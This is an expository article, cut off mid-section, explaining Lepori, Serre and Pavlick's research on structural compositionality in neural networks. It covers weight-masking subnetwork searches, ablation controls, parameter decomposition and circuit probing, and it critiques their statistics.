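# Lepori, Serre and Pavlick on compositional structure and subnetworks in neural networks

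## The question and the method of masking weights

A neural network computes its answers using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the answers are right. Because training evaluates only the answers, two networks can give the same answer on every example but compute it in quite different ways. *Structural compositionality* is the extent to which a network splits a task into subroutines and implements each in its own separable set of weights. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced the term and tested for the property in image and language models. Michael Lepori, a doctoral student at Brown University, then led two more studies by 2024, one on the intermediate steps of language models and one on how vision models determine whether two objects are the same.

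Lepori's usual example is a detector of blue circles. According to one theory of human cognition, a person looking at a blue circle registers a color and a shape and combines them. A network receives only a grid of pixel values. It might compute "blue" and "circle" separately and combine the results, or it might compare the whole image with a stored template and arrive at "blue circle" in one step, without representing blue separately from circle. The two methods give the same answers on the training images.

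Lepori studied physics and computer science at Johns Hopkins University and worked for a government contractor and two start-ups before coming to Brown. His joint advisers are Ellie Pavlick, a computational linguist at the LUNAR Lab, and Thomas Serre, a vision scientist. In a January 2024 interview for the Carney Institute's *Community Spotlight*, Lepori said he has two advisers because composition occurs in vision, language and reasoning, so studying it spans both their fields. The Serre Lab's undated page *Michael Lepori* lists him as a PhD student. His later work includes *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2025), on why large language models misread words such as "bank" in context.

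### Templates or parts

In 1988 the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks lack parts. They based their argument on what they called systematicity, meaning that anyone who can understand one sentence can also understand certain others. Every native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized an enormous phrase book could easily be able to say only one of these, since each entry is independent of the rest. The natural explanation of the difference is that sentences have constituents ("John", "loves", "the girl") which a speaker can move from slot to slot.

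Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has the same structure and that the networks of their day did not. In such a network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", and training might strengthen a connection from the first to the second. But the unit for "A and B" does not contain the unit for "A", and the connection depends on the statistics of the training examples. They did accept that a symbol system could run on a network. So if the Brown studies find separable parts in a trained network, Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the finding and call the network an implementation of a classical architecture. The finding would bear more directly on the separate belief that someone has to build the parts in.

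In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) described the issue in terms of variables. A rule such as "add -ing to any verb" has an open slot, so it applies equally to verbs the speaker has never encountered. Marcus wanted to bring research on networks together with an account of symbol manipulation, not to give up networks.

More recently, in *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the hypothesis that much of the mind works in a language-like format. One mark of such a format is that it has discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from the sentence "That is a pink square object" and leave the rest unchanged, whereas in a picture of a pink square, the same part represents both pink and square. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are milder about networks than this history might suggest. They think symbolic models fit several kinds of human data better than the deep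 networks compared with them so far, but they expressly do not claim that networks could never match those data.

Researchers used the apparent lack of compositional structure in neural networks as a main argument for adding explicit symbolic mechanisms to AI systems. If ordinary training doesn't produce separate parts, anyone who wants them has to build them in. Lepori and colleagues cite DreamCoder, which learns by writing small programs, as one such system. They also point out that networks without these mechanisms had succeeded at increasingly hard tasks. Either composition mattered less than its advocates thought, or the networks had learned some of it through ordinary training.

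### Behavior and representation

Most earlier experiments tested for compositionality by looking only at networks' behavior. A researcher would train a network on some combinations, say red circles and blue squares, and test it on others, say blue circles. Networks often failed these tests, and researchers usually concluded that networks do not represent the world compositionally.

Lepori and colleagues object that this conclusion does not follow. The leading definitions of compositionality concern how a system represents things, and a system with perfectly separate parts can still get a new combination wrong. Their example is a Bayesian network, a model that has explicit variables for color and shape and combines evidence about each with prior expectations. For instance, if the prior probability is 99% for red and 1% for blue, and the observed pixels are 20 times more likely if the object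 is blue, the odds still favor red by 99 to 20. The model would therefore classify a blue circle as red because of its prior, even though it has separate variables for color and shape and a rule for combining them.

Passing a test of generalization doesn't prove that a network has separate parts either, because a system with enough stored templates may have one close to any item in the test. These tests are still useful, as Lepori and colleagues say, because they show how a model will behave when someone relies on it. But finding out whether a network has separate parts requires looking for them directly.

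### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Where the parts might be depends on how the network is built. Most of the models in the three studies are transformers, the design behind today's large language models, though by the standards of 2026 they are small or old ones. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and square patches of the image in a vision model. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. A layer changes it by addition, in two steps:

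x → x + attention(x), then x → x + MLP(x)

The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, each head calculates how much to draw from each of the other positions, then adds a weighted mix of their information. In "the house near the fields is on fire", a head could give the position of "is" the information that "house" is singular. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons.

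ResNet50 is the exception among the models, an image network that slides small filters across the picture. The method below still applies to it, because the method only requires a model to have weights.

### Learning which weights to keep

The method starts with a *base model*, a network that has already learned the full task, and freezes its weights. The goal is to find a *binary mask*, a list with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to delete, that leaves a *subnetwork* performing a single subroutine, such as deciding whether one shape is inside another. There are too many possible masks to try them all, since ten weights allow 1,024 and each further weight doubles the number. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, does not apply directly because it makes small changes that lower the error, and each entry in the mask can only be zero or one.

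Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, found a way round this. They attach to each weight an ordinary number s and multiply the weight by sigmoid(βs), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The search then looks for the values of s that minimize

task loss(w × sigmoid(βs)) + λ · sum(sigmoid(βs))

The task loss measures the masked network's errors on the subroutine. At the start, β is 1 and the mask is soft, so every weight is partly included and small changes in s have small effects. During training, β rises exponentially and the mask hardens. In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, β rises to 200 over 90 passes through the data. Two weights with s fixed at 0.02 and −0.02 show the effect.

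| | β = 1 (start) | β ≈ 14 (halfway) | β = 200 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.570 | 0.982 |
| s = −0.02 | 0.495 | 0.430 | 0.018 |

The two weights are almost indistinguishable at the start, but by the end one is almost fully kept and the other almost fully removed, even though neither s has changed. In practice each s also changes, and its final sign determines whether the weight is kept. Savarese and colleagues finish by rounding, which keeps every weight with a positive s and deletes the rest.

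The second term of the formula penalizes size. Once the mask has hardened, its sum is the number of weights kept, and each one adds λ to the loss, which Lepori and colleagues set at 10^(−8). If a weight contributes nothing to the subroutine, the task loss has no effect on its s, so the penalty pushes s steadily down until the weight drops out. A weight stays if losing it would raise the task loss by more than λ. Keeping all of 25 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet50, would add 0.25 to the loss, while a network guessing among four options has a loss of about 1.39. The penalty is needed because a mask that kept nearly everything might perform the subroutine well, but it would include the weights used for the rest of the task, and deleting the weights it kept would leave hardly any network to examine.

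Savarese and colleagues wanted compact networks that work well, so they trained the weights and the mask together. Lepori and colleagues train only the mask. If the weights could change too, the search might simply teach the network the subroutine, and success would say nothing about the base model. With frozen weights the search can only delete. (It also leaves alone the biases, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by its weights.)

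Choosing which weights to delete is still a kind of training, though. With millions of weights to choose from, a search may be able to assemble a subnetwork that does the job even if the base model never used those weights together in that way. Lepori and colleagues therefore say that interpreting their results requires control models and a further check, *ablation*. Ablation takes little extra work, because swapping the mask's ones and zeros, so that 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, leaves the base model with the subnetwork cut out. If the network keeps "inside" in a separate set of weights, the remaining model should do badly on "inside" and still do well on the task's other subroutine. If the two are entangled, performance on both should drop by a similar amount.

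### Earlier masks, and a library

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) introduced the idea of masking a frozen network to find its parts, and inverting the mask as a check, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They used stochastic masks, drawing a new random mask at each step and adjusting the probability of keeping each weight. Savarese and colleagues had argued that such sampling makes training noisy and that the masks used in training differ from the one used afterwards. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick chose deterministic masking because Savarese and colleagues had shown that pruning with it leaves smaller subnetworks that perform better.

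Csordás and colleagues proposed that a modular network should use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when a function recurs. To test the first criterion, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. When they applied the addition mask to a simple feedforward network, it tended to add even when the input called for multiplication.

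Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse by training networks to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would have been enough, but the networks learned two. When the researchers inverted the mask for the first pair in the feedforward network, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair held at 94%. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

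They found a similar lack of reuse in SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. To address the problem of behavior and representation, they first trained the network on examples of every kind, so that it could do the whole task. They then learned a mask from a restricted set of commands that still contained all the rules. The masked network did poorly on the combinations left out of that set. This meant that some weights served particular combinations, and Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network had learned patterns rather than reusable rules.

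That is internal evidence against composition. Lepori and colleagues reply that Csordás and colleagues masked for subsets of the commands and never looked for a subnetwork that performs one operation within them, such as a general "repeat" that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. They describe the gap fairly, and *Break It Down* set out to fill it by searching for the subroutines of a single task. This does not overturn the SCAN result, because a network could have a separate part for "inside" and still fail to use it wherever it would help.

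The group later released the method as a free Python library, described in *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023). It works on several common families of models, including BERT, GPT-2, ResNet and vision transformers, and can mask whole neurons as well as single weights. Besides continuous sparsification, it offers a stochastic method and, as a baseline, the crude rule of deleting the smallest weights. They demonstrate the library on a two-layer transformer trained on both addition and multiplication. The subnetworks for the two tasks overlap almost entirely in the MLP block of the first layer but hardly at all in that of the second.

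## Structural compositionality and the search for separate subnetworks

Lepori and colleagues presented *Break It Down* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. It defines structural compositionality for tasks with a simple form, in which a rule C joins two subroutines:

C = SR1 AND SR2

To find out whether a base model trained on C keeps the two apart or has learned only their conjunction, Lepori and colleagues learn a mask for SR1 and measure accuracy on two sets of examples. In the target cases the right answer turns on SR1, and in the other cases it turns on SR2. A structurally compositional model should give

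accuracy(target) − accuracy(other) > 0 for the subnetwork

accuracy(target) − accuracy(other) < 0 for the base model after ablation

If the model has learned only the conjunction, both differences should be near zero.

### Inside and contact

In the Inside-Contact task, each image contains two shapes, which may touch and one of which may lie inside the other. The network receives four images and has to pick the odd one out, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. During training, three of the images show one shape inside the other and touching it, and the fourth lacks one or both of these properties. The network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, measures the similarity of every pair of lists, and picks the image least similar to the rest.

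Once the network has learned this, the researchers freeze it and train a mask for "inside" on a different puzzle. In this puzzle, the three matching images have one shape inside the other, the odd one out does not, and contact doesn't matter. A subnetwork that still responded to contact would make mistakes, so the search favors masks that remove that response.

For the test, Lepori and colleagues return to the original kind of puzzle, in which three images satisfy both conditions, except that the fourth now fails exactly one. If its shapes touch but neither is inside the other, only "inside" can identify it. A subnetwork that computed "inside" perfectly and nothing else would score 100% on these puzzles. It would have to guess on puzzles where the fourth image fails only the contact condition, and would score 25%, a difference of +75 points. Removing that subnetwork from an ideally modular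 network would reverse the scores and give −75. They count any accuracy below 25% as 25%, because otherwise two failing networks could appear to differ.

Two more image tasks, Inside-Number and Number-Contact, use a third subroutine, "number". In its puzzles, all the images except the odd one out contain the same number of shapes.

### Agreement in sentences

The language tasks have the same structure, with four sentences in place of four images. In subject-verb agreement, "the farmer near the parent is old" follows the rule because its subject and verb are both singular. "The senator to the side of the parents are young" breaks it. The two subroutines determine the number of the subject and of the verb. In reflexive anaphora, they determine the number of a pronoun such as "himself" and of its antecedent, the noun it refers to.

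A strict copy of the image tasks would also treat sentences with a plural subject and a plural verb as breaking the singular rule. Lepori and colleagues left these sentences out because they are grammatical, and a pretrained model that already distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences would have had to unlearn the distinction. Instead, they made separate singular and plural versions of each task. As a side effect, "both are singular" and "the two agree" give the same answer for every sentence in the singular version. A model could therefore learn agreement as one relation between two words and still classify every training sentence correctly.

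The relevant noun is also always the second word of the sentence, so a model can find its grammatical number without parsing. Lepori and colleagues accept this because they ask only whether a network keeps two subroutines separate, not how it carries out either one.

### Results

The researchers studied two image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and one language model, BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer. For each task they trained three networks from different random starting points, then ran the mask search three times for each network and subroutine. All of these networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the full task except one ResNet50, which reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact, leaving two accurate ResNet50 networks for that task.

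Lepori and colleagues also tried vision transformers with 6 and 12 layers, but excluded them because none reached the required 90%. The best scores were 46% on Inside-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number and 86% on Number-Contact. They had trained these transformers from scratch, and pretrained ones later did well on other visual tasks.

In all 16 combinations of model, task and subroutine, the subnetworks did significantly better on the target cases. Ablation had a significant effect at the 5% level in only eight. The table gives the χ² statistics for ablation; values above 3.84 are significant at that level. The main model is ResNet50 for images and BERT-Small for sentences.

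| Task and subroutine | Main model against zero | Main model against random networks | Wide ResNet50 against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact: inside | 1.42 | 2.44 | 0.87 |
| Inside-Contact: contact | 0.94 | 1.17 | 4.49 |
| Inside-Number: inside | 29.20 | 29.20 | 2.95 |
| Inside-Number: number | 21.73 | 48.95 | 2.50 |
| Number-Contact: contact | 40.26 | 57.47 | 296.96 |
| Number-Contact: number | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
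| Subject-verb: subject | 14.72 | 19.17 | – |
| Subject-verb: verb | 1.70 | 70.08 | – |
| Anaphora: pronoun | 5.60 | 122.64 | – |
| Anaphora: antecedent | 17.83 | 17.87 | – |

A χ² value does not show the direction of a difference, but Lepori and colleagues report that all the differences follow the expected pattern. They conclude that networks often implement at least some subroutines in modular subnetworks, though most do not decompose the task perfectly. Both subroutines of a task pass the ablation test in only two of the eight pairings of model and task (ResNet50 on Inside-Number and BERT-Small on anaphora). Wide ResNet50 does not reach significance on either subroutine of Inside-Number, the task on which ResNet50 gives the clearest result. "Contact" in Number-Contact is the only image subroutine that passes in both architectures.

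The p-values are probably somewhat too small. The analysis correctly groups runs by base model, but this leaves only three groups per test for images, and standard errors from so few groups tend to be too low. Still, if ablation never had a real effect, we would expect about one of the 16 results to be significant, and eight were.

### Pretraining

Lepori and colleagues then repeated the experiments with pretrained networks. For BERT-Small, they started from published weights pretrained on ordinary text. Ablation separated the subroutines more consistently, and the results varied less between runs. However, two of the three pretrained networks for singular anaphora reached only 65.5% and 63.5% on the task itself, so the comparison is weaker for that task.

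They pretrained ResNet50 with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, such as one rotated and one in gray, but saw no benefit. BERT-Small had been pretrained on a broad collection of text, in which agreement matters everywhere, while ResNet50 was pretrained only on unlabeled images from the three tasks. Because of this difference, it would be hasty to conclude that pretraining encourages modularity in language but not in vision.

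Lepori and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that networks optimized on compositional tasks naturally arrive at sparse solutions, which might explain why training would produce separate subnetworks. They propose this work as a starting point for a formal theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training is emerging and could support the study of networks' internal mechanisms. But the work they collect mostly describes coarse aggregate statistics and is still some way from predicting whether a subroutine such as "inside" will have its own weights.

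### Masks on random networks

Earlier research had shown that masking can reveal a working subnetwork even in an untrained network, so Lepori and colleagues also ran their search on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights. They again found subnetworks that did better on the target cases. For ResNet50, this advantage did not differ significantly between trained and random networks for any of the six subroutines. The result that was significant in all 16 combinations is therefore weak evidence about what the networks learned in training, and the case for structural compositionality depends mainly on the ablation results.

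After ablation, the trained and random networks differed in seven of ten comparisons. The three exceptions, all in ResNet50, were both subroutines of Inside-Contact and the "number" subroutine of Number-Contact. Lepori and colleagues take the overall contrast as evidence that their main results reflect the mechanisms of trained models. That is reasonable, but the control is less demanding than it looks. A random ResNet50 falls to chance on everything after ablation, so its difference is about zero, and comparing a trained network with it is nearly the same as comparing that network with zero. The same three results fail both comparisons.

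The results for BERT-Small were stranger. When the researchers ablated the subnetwork in a random BERT-Small, the remainder often did well on the target cases and badly on the others, the reverse of what modularity predicts. One possible explanation is that the remainder carries the subnetwork's signal with its sign flipped. In a single linear layer, the two outputs add up to the full layer's output, so this must happen if the full layer carries no useful signal. A similarity score based on products of pairs stays the same when both signs flip. Whatever the cause, this pattern affects how to read the table. For the verb subroutine, the trained networks differ strongly from random ones (70.08) but not significantly from zero (1.70), so training changed something, but this result does not show that the verb has separate weights.

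*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Many methods for explaining neural networks also return plausible explanations for random networks. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of a pretrained BERT with better than chance accuracy, but no layer did significantly better than in 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model.

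The test behind that experiment is simple. Run the same method on B randomized networks, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. Lepori and colleagues had three trained networks for each image task, and with only three the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25. Their regression can return much smaller values only because it relies on further assumptions about how results vary.

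The same paper recommends choosing a null model that fits the question, and lists partially trained networks and shuffled labels among the options. The choice matters for ablation because a random network has no skills to lose, so it cannot show whether a mask search could find an apparently separate part in a network whose skills are entangled. A closer control would divide the puzzles by something irrelevant to the rule, such as where the shapes lie in the image, learn a mask for one group, and check whether ablation seems to isolate that group too.

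### Choosing the mask settings

The comparison has a further problem, which Lepori and colleagues do not raise. For every trained network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of settings, from two learning rates, four starting values for the mask and three choices of which layers to mask. Among the settings whose subnetwork reached 90% on its own training task, they kept the one with the largest ablation difference on validation data, the same measure they then reported on test data.

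The separate test data protect against settings that happened to suit particular validation examples, but the chosen setting may still be atypical. The results show how well the best of 24 searches can separate two subroutines. This is fair evidence that a separating mask exists, but weaker evidence of how easy it is to find one.

Lepori and colleagues did not run this search on the random networks. They reused the settings selected for the trained networks to keep the two conditions as comparable as possible. In one respect this makes them less comparable, since only the trained networks had settings picked to produce the effect. This probably matters little for ResNet50, because a network that performs at chance on everything has no difference to enlarge. It could matter more for BERT-Small, where random networks gave large differences in the wrong direction and other settings might have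 shrunk or reversed them. Running the full search on the random networks would settle this, though the original search took about 2,450 hours of GPU time.

Ablation can also miss a part that exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. Either node alone is enough, so a search for a small working subnetwork could return either one, and deleting it would change nothing. A network with two copies of "inside" would fail the ablation test in the same way, so the eight nonsignificant results do not by themselves establish entanglement.

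### Size and overlap

Among the ResNet50 networks trained from scratch, the smallest subnetwork keeps 94,253 of 26.5 million masked weights, or 0.4%, and the largest keeps 8.2 million of 19.4 million, or 42%. If "inside" has its own weights, one might expect them to form a compact component, and 42% of the masked weights is hard to see as compact.

That largest subnetwork computes "contact" in a Number-Contact network. Lepori and colleagues write that "contact" appears to occupy a "small, modular subnetwork" while "number" is more diffuse. The ablation results support "modular", but the weight counts do not support "small", because the contact masks keep more weights than the number masks in two of the three networks. The contact masks keep 8.1 to 8.2 million weights in one of these, against 0.3 to 0.4 million for number, and 6.0 to 6.3 million in the other, against 0.2 to 0.7 million. In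 the third network, the contact masks keep about 1.0 million weights and the number masks about 1.8 million.

Some of this variation in mask size may come from the search, because the size penalty is weak and some masks start from higher values than others. Repeated runs with the same network and settings often give similar sizes, while sizes can differ eightfold between different networks with different settings. So a large mask may contain many weights that the subroutine does not need. Lepori and colleagues checked a related possibility by pruning the Number-Contact networks before looking for subroutines, and the results closely resembled the originals.

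They also measured whether the masks select different weights. For one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, they calculated the overlap in a set of masks by dividing the number of weights shared by all of them by the number that appear in any of them. The three masks for "inside" were almost identical, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.99 in every layer. The three for "number" overlapped much less, at 0.13 to 0.52. The overlap between the two subroutines was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the final two layers.

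This is good evidence that the two subroutines do not rely on the same weights, but not that training separated them. The "inside" masks keep about 27% of the weights and the "number" masks about 15%, and two random masks of those sizes would have an overlap of about 0.11. Lepori and colleagues compared only the weights common to all three masks for each subroutine, which further lowers the overlap expected by chance.

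### Finding parts without naming them

Researchers who use a mask search must first specify which subroutines to look for. If a network solves Inside-Contact by splitting the task some other way, masks for "inside" and "contact" will not reveal that split. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest unsupervised methods as a remedy.

The main development since then is parameter decomposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components:

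θ = P1 + P2 + … + Pn

A mask puts each weight wholly in or out of a subnetwork. This method instead lets two mechanisms share a weight, so that a weight of 0.7 could be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be few in number on any given input, and to be simple, which roughly means using few directions and few layers. The method doesn't require a list of subroutines. For each input, it estimates how much every component matters, keeps the most important ones, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output.

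Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. It recovered the mechanisms with small errors, including some that were spread over two layers. But each component could take as much memory as the whole network, and the method often needed extensive tuning, so they considered it suitable only for toy models.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach need less compute and depend less on its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that they did this by using rank-one matrices, the simplest possible pieces, and by training a function to predict which pieces matter for each input.

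In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Many have recognizable roles. For example, one piece in an attention layer responds to the word "it". A pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads at once, so a search that treated each head as a unit would have split up this mechanism.

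Their ablation test is also stricter than inverting a single mask. If two pieces cancel each other out, deleting both changes nothing, so a single test might wrongly count both as irrelevant, even though deleting either one alone would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the network still work when they remove any combination of the supposedly irrelevant pieces, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to check them all, so they test random ones and use an adversary to search for the most damaging.

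The decomposition only partly passes this test. With all its pieces in place, it predicts text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. Under random ablations the loss rises to 2.84, which the original model reached about 27% of the way through its training. When the adversary gets 20 steps to search, the KL divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original's is 0.83. With 160 steps it is 25, a clear failure. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not claim to have reached the right level.

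Parameter decomposition also starts from an assumption that Lepori and colleagues set out to test. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, since otherwise it could not be divided into functional units. A successful decomposition supports this assumption, but a poor one might mean either that the parts do not exist or that the method missed them. They decomposed about 28 million weights, slightly more than ResNet50 has, so researchers could try the method on an Inside-Contact network, without specifying either subroutine in advance, and see whether it finds a component for "inside".

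## Circuit probing for intermediate variables

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick designed the tasks in *Break It Down*, so they knew the parts of each one. Nobody can list the parts of ordinary language modeling this way, but one can often guess a single quantity that a model needs. For example, to continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to distinguish a plural subject from a singular one. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), they call such a quantity an *intermediate variable*. Their method, *circuit probing*, tests whether a particular block of a transformer computes the variable and whether the model's answers depend on it. They presented the method in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language modeling, and included it in their NeuroSurgeon library.

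### Decoding, computing and using a variable

A researcher may be able to decode a variable from a network's activations even though the network never computes it. Suppose a network receives a number b and passes it along unchanged. Anyone who can read b from the activations can square it, so b² is decodable, but the squaring happens outside the network. A network may also compute a variable that no later layer uses.

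The usual tool for finding variables is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A high score shows that the variable can be decoded, but the network may not compute it, because the probe may have learned part of the computation during its own training. The network also may not use the variable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists have the same problem. They can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

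### From mask to ablation

To use circuit probing, a researcher first chooses a variable, a block and a token position. Continuous sparsification then learns a binary mask, this time over whole neurons, while the base model's weights stay frozen. (In an attention block, "neurons" means columns of the weight matrices.) The neurons that the mask keeps form a *circuit*. Training pushes the mask to make the block's outputs, the vectors it adds to the residual stream, cluster by the variable's value. For example, if the variable is the subject's grammatical number, outputs for singular subjects should point in a different direction from outputs for plural subjects.

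The soft nearest neighbors loss measures this clustering. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain it by imagining that each output i draws a random neighbor, with closer outputs more likely. The probability of drawing one with the same value is

p(i) = [sum of e^(−d(i, j)/T) over same-value outputs j] / [sum of e^(−d(i, k)/T) over all other outputs k]

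loss = −average of log p(i)

where d is a distance and T, the temperature, sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Lepori and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Suppose an output has two neighbors, only one of which has the same value, and T is 1. If both are at right angles to it, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the same-value neighbor points in the same direction and the other in the opposite direction, p rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

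The formula in the circuit probing paper lacks the logarithm and the minus sign before the distance. Omitting the logarithm doesn't change the ideal arrangement, but it gives badly placed outputs less weight: at p = 0.01, the logarithm makes the slope 100 times steeper. Omitting the minus sign would push same-value outputs apart, contrary to the text, so "distance" presumably means similarity.

Once the mask is ready, the researchers pick one output at random for each value of the variable and assign every held-out output to the closest of these examples. This test is strict because the classifier can learn almost nothing from one example per value. It is also stricter than the loss, which Frosst and colleagues note can be low even when the outputs for a single value form several separate clusters, only one of which an example can represent. Finally, the researchers ablate the circuit by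 inverting the mask and check whether the model's answers change.

Two older methods are also meant to test whether a network uses a variable. In *amnesic probing*, a researcher erases everything in the activations that a linear probe could use to read the variable, then checks the model's answers. With *counterfactual embeddings*, the researcher adjusts the activations until a probe reads a different value, then puts them back into the model to see whether its answer changes to match the new value.

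### Squares or sums

In the first experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to compute a² − b² mod 113, the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Lepori and colleagues trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then searched its attention block for the intermediate variables a², b², a + b and a − b.

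| | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing accuracy | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of parameters in the circuit | 53.3% | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Network's accuracy after ablation | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Network's accuracy after amnesic probing | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

The network squares its inputs rather than computing their sum and difference. For the sum and the difference, the size penalty emptied the mask, so ablation removed nothing and accuracy stayed at 100%. For the squares, ablation reduced accuracy to chance, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each circuit holds over half of the attention block's parameters, and deleting that many might ruin the network whichever ones were chosen. The two circuits also share some parameters, since their sizes add up to 106.8% of the block.

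Other tests better support the conclusion that the network computes a² and −b² rather than a + b and a − b. Distributed alignment search, which swaps a variable's value between inputs, changed the answer as predicted in 98% of cases for a² and 99% for −b², but only 1% for a + b and a − b. When Lepori and colleagues retrained the network on a² alone, it learned faster than an untrained network, but when they retrained it on a + b, it learned more slowly.

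The older methods do worse here. Linear probes decoded a + b with 0% accuracy, yet erasing it by amnesic probing lowered the network's accuracy by about 65 points, so the erasure must have damaged something else. Counterfactual embeddings always changed the linear probes' predictions as intended, but the network then gave the matching answer only 1% of the time, even for a² and −b². Lepori and colleagues conclude that these embeddings change the probe's prediction without changing the variable the network uses.

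### One shared variable and two separate ones

The second experiment tests whether a network reuses a computation shared by two tasks. The answer to Task 1 depends on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the answer to Task 2 depends on a mod 29 and c mod 23. Every input contains a, b and c, along with a token that specifies the task. For each task, circuit probes and linear probes found the two relevant variables but not the third. Nonlinear probes found all three, which is consistent with the concern that a flexible probe does some of the computation itself.

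The circuits for the two "free" variables, b mod 31 and c mod 23, are nearly the same in one of the attention block's two weight matrices but mostly separate in the other. Lepori and colleagues therefore ablated circuits only in the matrix where they differ.

| Method | Variable targeted | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | Shared, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
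| Circuit probing | Shared, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Circuit probing | Task 1's free variable | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Circuit probing | Task 2's free variable | 48% | 4.8% |
| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on Task 1 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on Task 2 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Amnesic probing | Task 1's free variable | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Amnesic probing | Task 2's free variable | 3.7% | 4.5% |

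The asymmetry for the free variables, which amnesic probing misses completely, is evidence of separation, but the separation is partial. After the researchers removed Task 1's free variable, the network got 72% of Task 2 wrong, and after they removed Task 2's, it got 52% of Task 1 wrong. These figures also come from the matrix where the circuits overlap least. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size would show how much of the damage comes simply from deleting that many weights, but Lepori and colleagues introduce that control only in their fourth experiment.

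The evidence for reuse is weaker, because deleting almost any essential part of the network would ruin performance on both tasks. If the network does reuse a mod 29, it differs from Csordás and colleagues' networks, which learned two separate adders. But reuse is easier here because the input a appears at the same position in both tasks, while their two additions had separate inputs and outputs.

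### A circuit that forms gradually

Some networks memorize their training examples and only much later learn to handle new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. The third experiment uses a one-layer transformer that does this when trained to compute a² + b mod 113. Its accuracy on new pairs rises slowly until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then climbs to almost 100% by epoch 17,500.

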